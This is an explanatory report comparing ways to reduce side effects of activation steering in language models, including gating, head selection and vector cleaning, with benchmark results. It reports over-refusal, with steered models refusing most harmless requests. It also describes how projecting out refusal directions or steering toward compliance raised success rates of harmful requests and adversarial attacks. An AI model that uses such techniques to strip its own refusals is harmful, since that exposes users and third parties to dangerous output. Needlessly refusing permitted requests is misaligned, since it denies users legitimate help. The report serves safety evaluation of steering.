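# Reducing the side effects of activation steering in language models: input gates, head selection and feature-level methods compared

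## What activation steering does and why it has side effects

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. It alters the intermediate values that the model computes between receiving a text and predicting the next word, and leaves the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) unchanged. Usually the operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to these values. The vector represents a behaviour such as refusing requests, flattering the user or writing cheerfully. The method takes little compute because it needs example texts but no further training, and the operator can turn it up, down or off.

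Steering rarely changes only the behaviour the operator intended. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that becomes more concise and also comes across as less expert. Any unintended change is a side effect, including lost fluency, needless refusals, weaker safety or worse answers to exam questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that both the intended effect and the damage can vary sharply with the strength of the steering and where in the model it is applied.

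### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a small model common in steering research, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The vectors it computes along the way are called its activations.

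Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer computes its output from the stream and adds it back in, where it stays for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Part of each layer processes each position separately. The rest consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. In "Anna put down her cup", a head might copy information about Anna to the position of "her". Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run independently and in parallel, and that their outputs add up. Researchers can therefore measure how much a single head contributes to the stream, and change its output without changing the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

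This additive design makes steering possible. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) observe in *Locus* that a vector added from outside is structurally the same as another component's output, so the later layers process it like anything else in the stream.

### Building and applying a steering vector

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that properties of text correspond to directions in activation space, so that moving an activation along a direction strengthens or weakens the property. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, that some properties work approximately this way, from a strong version, that nearly all do. He considers the strong version almost certainly false. Steering needs only the weak version, as long as the behaviour being steered is one of the properties that work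 this way.

The usual way to find the direction is the difference of means. The operator collects one set of texts that show the behaviour and another set that lack it, runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

While the model writes, the operator adds this vector to the activation h at that layer:

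h' = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The best-known version of this recipe comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It uses each multiple-choice question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. It then adds the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

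A different operation takes a direction away. Let d be the vector of length one that points the same way as v. Then

h' = h − (h·d)d

Here h·d measures how far the activation extends along d, and the subtraction leaves nothing along that direction. Researchers call this projecting the direction out, or directional ablation. It has no strength to tune, which is convenient, but Vu and Nguyen (2025) note in *Angular Steering* that removing the direction entirely rules out partial suppression. Addition pushes every activation by the same amount, however much of the behaviour is already present, while projection removes only what the activation already has along d.

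### A two-axis example

Suppose an activation had two coordinates instead of thousands. The first measures the target behaviour, say a warm tone, and the second measures safety, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The numbers in this example are invented.

The average activation is (4, 2) on warm texts and (1, 3) on neutral texts, so the difference of means is v = (3, −1). The warm texts were slightly less safe, perhaps because their writers had the assistant agree to everything. With α = 2, steering shifts the state by (6, −2), which raises warmth by 6, as the operator wanted, but also lowers safety by 2 as a side effect.

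Adding v produces this shift from any starting point. A neutral state at (1, 3) moves to (7, 1), and an already warm state at (4, 2) moves to (10, 0). Projecting out v instead would move (4, 2) to (1, 3) and leave (1, 3) unchanged. This suppresses warmth but also raises safety by 1, because v combines an increase in warmth with a decrease in safety.

The projected state equals the neutral average in this example only because the numbers are so neat. In a real model it may not be meaningful at all, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that some models then produce nonsense.

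### Three sources of side effects

Tallini and colleagues stress that a difference of means contains every difference between the two sets of examples. The model cannot separate the difference the operator wanted from the others. If the warm texts are also longer, more compliant and more often about holidays, v also points a little towards length, compliance and holidays. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the output of such a vector as a wide, entangled range of topics.

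Careful pairing helps keep unrelated content out of the vector. In the multiple-choice format, both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its subject cancels out. The answer letter differs within each pair and does not cancel, and Panickssery and colleagues note that activations always separate by whether the letter was A or B. The answer that shows the behaviour therefore has to be A about as often as B, or the vector will partly steer the model towards one letter.

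Better examples cannot remove all of the mixing, because some of it comes from the model. Steering can change two properties independently only if their directions are perpendicular. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and researchers suspect that models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, some directions must overlap. Braun cites a case where steering towards positive sentiment also makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, which is close to the invented example. Some overlap may also come from the concepts themselves, since toxic text is usually negative in sentiment.

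Plain steering also causes side effects because it acts on inputs that don't need it. The formula h' = h + αv has no term for whether the input calls for steering. A refusal vector is useful when someone asks for a story that glorifies suicide, but in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), the same vector also made the model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. Steering can also be unnecessary within a single answer, where many tokens may have nothing to do with the behaviour. In the two-axis example, every such input or token loses 2 units of safety and gains only unneeded warmth.

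The remaining cause of side effects is the size of the shift. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that, for inputs the model handles well, the activations at each layer lie in a limited region, and that training has fitted the later layers to turn points in that region into sensible text. A small step along v stays near the region, but a large one leaves it. The later layers then have to decode values unlike those seen in training, so the text becomes repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Xu and colleagues do not specify the region's shape, and their explanation requires only that decoding becomes less reliable, on average, as the shift grows.

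The addition formula does not constrain h' to that region, and according to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the drift can build up as the intervention repeats from token to token. Large shifts are also common. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer.

It is also hard to find one value of α that suits all inputs. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Distribution Steering* that a fixed strength can be too weak for one prompt and push another out of the natural range. The right strength also depends on the layer. Vu and Nguyen point out that activations tend to grow longer with depth, so an addition that is mild near the end of the model may be drastic near the start.

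### What a gate can and cannot change

The remedies for side effects change different parts of the formula. Applied to v = (3, −1) with α = 2, they give these shifts:

| Remedy | Calculation | Shift (target behaviour, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × (3, −1) | (6, −2) |
| Gate, closed | 2 × 0 × (3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Gate, open | 2 × 1 × (3, −1) | (6, −2) |
| Steering one of two heads | 2 × (2.8, −0.2) | (5.6, −0.4) |
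| Removing the safety component | 2 × (3, 0) | (6, 0) |

A gate is a rule that sets, from the current input or activation, whether or how much to steer. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write its general form as

h' = h + α g(h) v

where g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. Steering that passes through a gate is input-conditional steering: its effect depends on the input. In the method of Lee and colleagues, known as CAST, g is a switch that turns on when the prompt's activations resemble a stored pattern. Other gates take intermediate values, often from a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations.

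A gate multiplies the whole vector, so it cannot improve the vector's proportions. A half-open gate gives (3, −1), which still loses one unit of safety for every three of warmth gained. The reduction in side effects comes entirely from the inputs on which the gate stays shut. If one input in ten needs steering and the gate never errs, the average loss of safety falls from 2 to 0.2 per input, but the input that needs steering still loses the full 2. Fereidouni and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier gates, which control when to steer but, once open, add the full vector to every coordinate, including those that carry no information about the behaviour.

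Every gate depends on being able to recognise which inputs need steering. If it opens on an input that does not need steering, it causes the −2, and if it stays shut on one that does, the operator gets 0 instead of 6.

### What "semantic gating" means

The literature has no fixed definition of semantic gating and no standard terms for gates. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses contextual gates, which adapt the strength of several steering vectors to the current activation. One variant of *IDEEA* (2026) sorts example activations into clusters and steers each new activation in the direction that belongs to the nearest cluster, on the assumption that nearby activations have similar meanings. It has no switch. *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025) uses "semantic gate" for a penalty on the scores of candidate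 output words, which involves no steering vector.

In this report, semantic gating means input-conditional steering in which an estimate of the text's meaning determines whether to steer, how strongly, or in which direction. The contextual gates qualify to the extent that the activation reflects meaning, and the cluster method qualifies because it selects a direction. The penalty on output words does not qualify. A rule that switched steering on whenever a prompt contained a word from a fixed list would be input-conditional but not semantic.

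A gate estimates intent by comparing vectors or applying a classifier, but the result may track phrasing, language or topic instead. For example, a gate may confuse a question about how burglars open locks with a request for help with a burglary, because the two share most of their vocabulary.

### Selecting heads and separating the parts of the vector

Head selection changes where steering is applied. Suppose v is the sum of contributions from two attention heads, (2.8, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.8). With α = 2, steering only the first head gives a shift of (5.6, −0.4). This adds 0.4 units less warmth than steering both heads, but avoids four fifths of the damage to safety. Raising α to about 2.14 would restore the full 6 units of warmth and reduce safety by roughly 0.43, still far less than the 2 units lost when steering both heads.

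The method assumes that a few heads produce the behaviour and that different heads cause the side effect. This may be true, since Elhage and colleagues note that each head works in a comparatively small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to entirely separate parts. However, if each of the two heads had contributed (1.5, −0.5), dropping one would have halved both the benefit and the harm, which a smaller α does just as well.

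Even the favourable case leaves −0.4, because the selected head's contribution includes an unwanted part. Tallini and colleagues therefore argue that head selection is not enough, since a difference of means within well-chosen heads still contains unwanted directions. The simple sum is also exact only at the point of addition. When the heads are in different layers, steering the earlier one changes the later one's input.

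Feature-level methods and vector cleaning change the contents of the vector. A feature-level method breaks an activation or a steering vector into many smaller directions, called features, and steers along those that belong to the target behaviour. It often uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Vector cleaning identifies an unwanted direction and subtracts it from v before steering. In the example, the safety direction is s = (0, 1), so the cleaned vector is v − (v·s)s = (3, 0), and scaling it by α = 2 gives (6, 0). Here the safety direction is projected out of the steering vector only, so the model's own activations keep their safety component.

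Both approaches depend on being able to separate the wanted and unwanted parts. This is possible in the example because the axes are perpendicular and the operator knows what they mean. If the model represented warmth partly through a lower readiness to refuse, removing the safety component would also remove some of the warmth. The operator also has to name the unwanted directions in advance, so the cleaning would not remove a loss of arithmetic skill along some third axis.

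A cleaned vector can still be long enough to push activations outside their usual range. Cleaning the shift changes it from (6, −2) to (6, 0), which only reduces its length from about 6.3 to 6, so the risk hardly changes.

The coordinates describe the model's state at the layer where the operator steers, and later layers transform that state before the model produces a word. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction is no evidence that steering is safe. A shift of (6, 0), which has no safety component at the steered layer, may therefore still change the model's refusals.

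## Measuring side effects before choosing a mitigation

A steering vector's geometry predicts its side effects poorly, so the operator has to measure them by running the steered model before choosing a mitigation.

### Sweeping the strength and drawing the front

The operator first decides how to score the intended effect (for example, by the share of flattering answers), which prompts to score it on, and how large a change would be enough. The operator then tests for side effects, and these tests need to cover many behaviours that seem unrelated to the target. Ong and colleagues steered three open models and had another model judge the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical change was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but steering with random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

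Ong and colleagues found that about 64% of the variation lay along one axis, from elaborate answers to terse ones, so even a small set of tests can catch many side effects. It won't catch all of them, because roughly half of the significant effects remained after that axis was removed, and safety behaviours fitted the pattern differently in different model families. The choice of prompts also matters, because a change in behaviour is visible only on prompts where that behaviour could appear. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, from vague requests to borderline-harmful ones.

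Next, the operator runs every test at several values of α, including zero, and plots the intended effect against the damage. Suppose three settings give effects of 4, 6 and 5 units, with damage of 1, 2 and 3. The third setting can be ruled out because the second has more effect and less damage. The first two lie on the Pareto front, where a larger effect always comes with more damage.

Picking a point on the front requires deciding how much damage is tolerable. *How Far Can You Steer?* limits the loss on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks are MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (everyday events). From nine strengths between −2 and 2, the paper selects the one with the largest effect whose loss stays within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. It then keeps that setting fixed and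 repeats the tests on new questions.

The intended effect survived this check almost unchanged, averaging 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. The protection of capabilities was less reliable:

| Loss allowed | Cases with a usable strength (of 56) | Cases that passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
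| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The paper acknowledges that some of the failures at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage. Even so, an operator who reported only the selection results would have overstated the safety of many settings.

Freezing the steering strength α also matters because an operator who retuned it for each test could report a set of good results that no single setting achieves. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering under changing conditions, avoids this by selecting one strength on calibration data and keeping it for all later tests.

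### Comparing methods at equal effect

Comparing mitigations at equal α can be unfair, because a method may reduce side effects only by steering less. With the vector v = (3, −1) from the two-axis example and α = 2, steering only every second token reduces the average shift over all tokens from (6, −2) to (3, −1). This halves both the loss of safety and the gain in warmth, which is the same average result as plain steering with α = 1. To gain 6 units of warmth, the new method needs α = 4, and it then loses 2 units of safety, as plain steering does with α = 2.

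The fair procedure is to choose a target effect, find the strength at which each method reaches it, and compare the side effects at those strengths. For a gate, the effect has to be measured on the inputs that call for steering, because a gate that wrongly stays shut on half of them will cause fewer side effects simply by steering less often.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* set α for steering at every token, then kept it fixed while steering only a random share of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, and on Gemma-2 2B, steering fewer tokens lowered perplexity and repetition. Steering fewer tokens therefore seems to reduce side effects while keeping most of the benefit, but toxicity scores can get so close to zero that they hide the extra effect of steering every token. In the emotion tasks on Llama, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75%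 of the effect, and a smaller α might do about as well. The best steering strength also tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell.

The same paper compares steering random tokens with steering a block of tokens at the start of the prompt. At the same nominal share of tokens, steering random tokens had the larger effect. When both versions applied the same amount of steering, this remained true on some tasks but not others.

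Matching the size of the shift is better than matching α, but it doesn't guarantee equal effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures size relative to the original activation:

ρ = ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

In the two-axis example, the shift (6, −2) is twice as long as the neutral activation (1, 3), so ρ = 2. In the paper, the ρ produced by a single α varied widely between models and between layers. Two shifts with the same ρ can still change the text by different amounts, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others.

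In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compare the effects of steering vectors after adjusting each one to change the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. With this disturbance matched, a vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) moved the answer score of Qwen3-14B by 4.23. One random direction in twenty moved it by about 2.35 or more, over half as much. Researchers who don't test random directions can therefore credit a vector with an effect that comes partly from disturbing the model in any direction. Testing a single random direction is not enough to rule this out.

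*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) comes closer to the equal-effect procedure. It matches the fixed-strength methods on average concept score, then plots task improvement against perplexity.

Mitigations should also be compared with prompting, because an operator who compares them only with plain steering may overlook a better option. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots effect against side effects for 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method had a greater effect than the better prompting baseline without also having greater side effects. However, the side-effect score gives equal weight to eleven measures, and some steering methods beat the prompt on individual measures. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which allowed it to produce stronger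 effects.

### Scoring effectiveness and entanglement

A curve is hard to summarise across many behaviours, and several benchmarks reduce each setting to a few numbers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, use two formulas, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

Effectiveness = average over target tests of (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

Entanglement = √(average over off-target tests of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

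Effectiveness is the gain divided by the headroom, which is the distance from the starting score to a perfect score of 1. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 has an effectiveness of 25%, because it gains 0.10 of a possible 0.40. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is half as large but has an effectiveness of 50%, because only 0.10 was possible.

Entanglement is the root mean square of the off-target changes. Suppose three off-target scores change by 2, −10 and 4 points. The squares are 4, 100 and 16, which average 40, so entanglement is the square root of 40, or about 6.3 points. A plain average of the changes would be about −1.3, because gains and losses partly cancel. Squaring prevents this and gives large changes more weight.

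Siu and colleagues deliberately do not divide entanglement by headroom. If they did, a one-point change on a test where the model already scores 99% would count as much as a 100-point change from a score of zero.

The entanglement formula treats improvements and losses alike, so an entanglement of 6.3 may partly reflect improvements. The result also depends on the test set. If one test out of 18 falls by 10 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is only about 2.4, and adding more unaffected tests would lower it further. Entanglement is useful for comparing methods on the same tests, but the operator still has to look at the individual changes.

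Siu and colleagues also report the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement. This ratio can make a weak method look excellent, because 7% effectiveness with 1% entanglement gives the same ratio as 70% with 10%. In their results, the LAT method has ratios above 7 for reducing bias on two models, although no method closed as much as 20% of the gap on bias.

### Which behaviours SteeringSafety found most exposed

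The benchmark covers nine safety perspectives with 18 datasets. Siu and colleagues steered five of them: refusal, two kinds of bias and two kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements). They measured the other four but did not steer them: social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgement. For refusal, "effective" steering meant making the model answer harmful requests, so high effectiveness there means high vulnerability.

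Siu and colleagues ran five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three build their vectors from a difference of means, then either add the direction, project it out or shift activations to a reference level along it. The other two, including LAT, use the direction along which the example activations vary most. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on validation data, after discarding settings that changed next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. The results compare the methods at their best settings, without matching the size of their steering effects.

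Social behaviours suffered most, with losses of up to 76%. This group includes sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations needlessly. Moral and political judgement also changed a great deal. Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2% whichever perspective was steered. An operator who checks only reasoning questions would therefore be testing the area where this benchmark found the least damage.

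Side effects differed by model and steering method. Removing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much worse on explicit bias and everyday morality but had negligible effects on both in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, two methods that both reduced unsupported statements had opposite effects on statements that contradicted the supplied text. Gating lowered entanglement for most targets but did not eliminate it. Finding few side effects in one model is weak evidence that there will be few in another model, or in the same model with a vector built differently.

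### Harmless goals and weaker refusals

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two harmless goals, which a developer might expect to be safer than the openly unsafe goal of removing refusal. One vector made models more willing to answer harmless requests, and the other made them write JSON, a structured format that software can read. Both vectors came from harmless examples.

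Steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 63% to 69% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 69% to 81% on Gemma-7B-it. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma, but only from 2% to 0% on Llama-3, which rarely refused them to begin with.

Xiong and colleagues then used 400 harmful requests to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. On Llama-3, the compliance vector raised this rate from 2% to 38.5% for plainly worded requests. It prevented two needless refusals per hundred harmless requests but added about 36 harmful answers per hundred harmful ones. The JSON vector raised the rate on Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%, although output format has no obvious connection to safety.

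Under adversarial prompting, Llama-2's rate was already 77% without steering and rose to 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. In two further adversarial tests, compliance steering raised the rate from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, while JSON steering raised it to 14% and 26%. The larger test is better evidence, because these two had only 50 requests each and the JSON increases amount to two or three requests. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat safety tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

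Testing a steered model only on plain harmful requests can miss a loss of safety. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models away from needless refusal. The models largely kept their fluency, general knowledge, mathematical ability and refusal of plain harmful requests, but they became substantially easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts, even with vectors built to preserve proper refusals. The paper also tabulates the tests in twelve earlier works on steering. Eight checked fluency or general performance, but none checked whether related safety behaviour survived adversarial prompts.

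### Stable exam scores and changed refusals

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for changes in refusal that the usual capability scores did not reveal. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. In preventative steering, a developer adds such a vector during fine-tuning, to reduce how far training shifts the weights toward the trait, and removes it before the model is used. Unlike ordinary steering, this method affects the weights, but it poses the same measurement problem.

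The audit fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. Within any series of runs, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, changed far more when the vector represented hallucination:

| Model | Strength 0 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% |
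| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% |

These models became safer on HarmBench, but the steering was meant to reduce hallucination, which remained at 70% or more on every model. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals by itself, so part of the safety gain may have come from the steering counteracting that effect. The audit measured compliance only with unsafe requests, so it doesn't show whether the models began to refuse harmless ones.

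For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the results varied by benchmark. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success started and ended at 48% on HarmBench and fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, but compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences are uncertain, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drops of 39 to 85 points in the table.

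Tang and colleagues could not compare preventative steering with ordinary steering at equal effect because the two methods started from different models. Ordinary steering started from the original models, which showed the traits in 4% to 34% of cases, while preventative steering started from fine-tuned models, which showed them in 89% to 100%. When the starting points are this far apart, it is better to report both curves without ranking the methods.

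Fine-tuning can also change what a steering vector does. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

An overall score can hide which answers steering changed. Suppose a model gives 50 stereotyped, 30 unstereotyped and 20 unrelated answers. Steering could raise the unstereotyped answers to 45 by removing 15 stereotyped ones, or by removing 15 unrelated ones and leaving every stereotype in place. A score that counts only unstereotyped answers would improve equally in both cases. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning crowds activations into fewer directions and so entangles behaviours. Whether or not they are right, a vector that passed its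 tests on a base model needs new tests on the fine-tuned version.

### A minimum test set

An operator who cannot test dozens of behaviours can still test for the failures that recur in these experiments. Every test needs an unsteered baseline and the same frozen settings.

| Test | What to run | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity, repetition, and whether answers end | Text that loops or falls apart |
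| Knowledge | A broad exam such as MMLU, plus worked mathematics | Lost skill on unrelated questions |
| Open-ended work | Ordinary writing and advice tasks, scored for the intended effect and for following the request | An effect that exists only in multiple choice, or fluent answers that miss the point |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Apparent safety that comes from refusing too much |
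| Several safety benchmarks | Harmful requests from different sets, plain and adversarial | Weakened refusals that one benchmark misses |
| Long conversations | Ten or more turns | Repetition that builds up, or an effect that fades |

Fluency is the first thing to measure because the other scores are hard to interpret when the text is broken. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), activation steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 scenarios. On gpt-oss-20b, it broke nearly all the text in 3 of 6 scenarios.

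Side effects should be measured on a multi-step task as well as a knowledge exam. *How Far Can You Steer?* selected steering settings that allowed a loss of up to 3 points on its protected benchmarks. Those settings lowered scores by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside those benchmarks. The sample had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

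Open-ended answers need their own test because the same settings can affect them differently from multiple-choice answers. In open-ended answers, scored from 0 to 4, steering changed sycophancy as intended, lowering it from 2.29 to 1.35 or raising it to 2.77. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way the vector pointed. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. An operator who relied on the multiple-choice results would have deployed a hallucination control that works in only one direction and a refusal control that doesn't work as intended.

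Small faults can accumulate over a long conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests Llama-3.3-70B over 5 and 10 turns, counting sentences that closely resemble earlier ones and four-word sequences that recur. Both counts rise as any conversation grows, so only the excess over an unsteered conversation of the same length counts as a side effect. The intended effect can also fade. In *DIAL* (2026), which steers at every token, the score for the target concept fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth, compared with 0.16 without steering. A steering strength chosen using single answers may therefore be too weak later in a conversation, and raising it to compensate would change the balance between the intended effect and side effects in the early turns.

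## Deciding from the prompt whether to steer

The simplest way to limit the damage a steering vector does is to steer only the prompts that need it. A prompt gate makes this decision once, before the model starts writing its response. The best-known is CAST, which Lee and colleagues built to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

### How CAST builds and applies its gate

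CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector, in this case one that induces refusal. The condition vector represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests, and is used only to detect prompts of that type. An operator can therefore change which prompts trigger a refusal without rebuilding the behaviour vector.

Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday tasks, and combined each with 100 pairs of typical reply openings, one refusing and one complying, to make 10,000 pairs. They averaged the activations over the openings only, because the two versions differ only there. For the condition vector, a language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and the researchers matched each with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged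 these activations over every token, since signs of harm may appear anywhere in a prompt.

CAST then applies principal component analysis instead of taking a difference of means. It subtracts the overall average from the activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. This direction, the condition vector, separates harmful from harmless prompts if harmfulness is the largest difference in the data. If something else varies more, the vector captures that difference instead. For example, Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all tokens may introduce a bias related to length. CAST computes a separate vector for each layer.

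When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto the condition vector c and measures the cosine similarity between h and the result:

proj(h) = ((h·c) / (c·c)) c

similarity = (h·proj(h)) / (‖h‖ ‖proj(h)‖)

Suppose h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0). The projection of h onto c is (3, 0), and the similarity between h and its projection is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. An activation of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because its projection is (−3, 0) and the negative signs cancel. The score measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector, but not whether it points along the vector or against it. CAST also applies tanh to the projection, which does not remove this symmetry.

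A high score therefore need not mean a harmful prompt, and at some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones. A grid search settles the matter by trying combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction ("greater than" or "less than") on the training prompts. It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the search set the gate to open when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. For Zephyr, it set the gate to open when the similarity at layer 2 was above 0.558. Each model needs its own search, and the operator has to choose the steering strength and steered layers by hand.

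The model reads the whole prompt in one pass before it writes anything, and CAST checks the prompt during that pass. If the gate opens, CAST adds the refusal vector while the model generates every token of the answer; otherwise the model runs unsteered. This single check takes little compute, but a false alarm affects the entire answer, and CAST cannot start steering partway through if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

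### Combining and reversing conditions

An operator can combine several conditions with OR, for example by adding the refusal vector if the prompt resembles hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Each condition has its own vector, threshold and layer. The false alarms also add up. If two conditions each trigger wrongly on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rule triggers wrongly on up to 4%.

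Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for five categories: hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. They made the training prompts by having a language model rewrite Alpaca instructions for each category while keeping their structure. For example, a request for three adjectives describing a day became a request for three aspects of copyright law, or three actions for a heist. Keeping the structure the same makes the gate less likely to respond to sentence form instead of subject.

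Reversing the comparison opens the gate on exactly the prompts that previously left it closed. A condition vector for health questions can then enforce the rule "refuse everything not about health" without listing the forbidden topics. The reversed rule also worked on gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, four categories absent from training.

The reversed rule, which refuses everything outside a permitted category, worked less reliably when that category was closer in meaning to the others. Lee and colleagues measured this closeness as the average distance between each category and the others, using a separate model that represents sentences as vectors. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other requests better than restricting it to legal opinions, which is a practical problem because an operator is much more likely to want a legal assistant. Errors also have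 a different consequence under the reversed rule, because failing to recognise a legal question means refusing a legitimate user.

Operators can also subtract the refusal vector under one condition and add it under another. Lee and colleagues found that combining these rules could weaken the added refusals because some of the conditions conflicted.

### Refusal rates with and without the gate

The main test used 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 450 harmful ones from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Lee and colleagues ran it on seven models. The table gives refusal rates for four of them:

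| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Steered without a gate | Steered with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro (8B) | Harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat (1.8B) | Harmful | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| | Harmless | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT (7B) | Harmful | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% |
| | Harmless | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta (7B) | Harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
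| | Harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |

Without a gate, the refusal vector made these models refuse about nine in ten harmless requests. CAST prevented almost all of those refusals and kept most of the refusals of harmful requests. On Hermes, compared with ungated steering, it lowered the refusal rate by about 89 percentage points on harmless prompts and about 15 on harmful ones.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often each gate opened. On harmful prompts, ungated steering raised Hermes's refusal rate by 78.7 points and gated steering by 64. If the vector works equally well on prompts the gate selects and on the rest, the gate opened on about 81% of harmful prompts. The same calculation gives 81% to 83% for all four models. For harmless prompts, it gives about 1% on OLMo, 1.5% on Hermes, 2% on Qwen and 7% on Zephyr.

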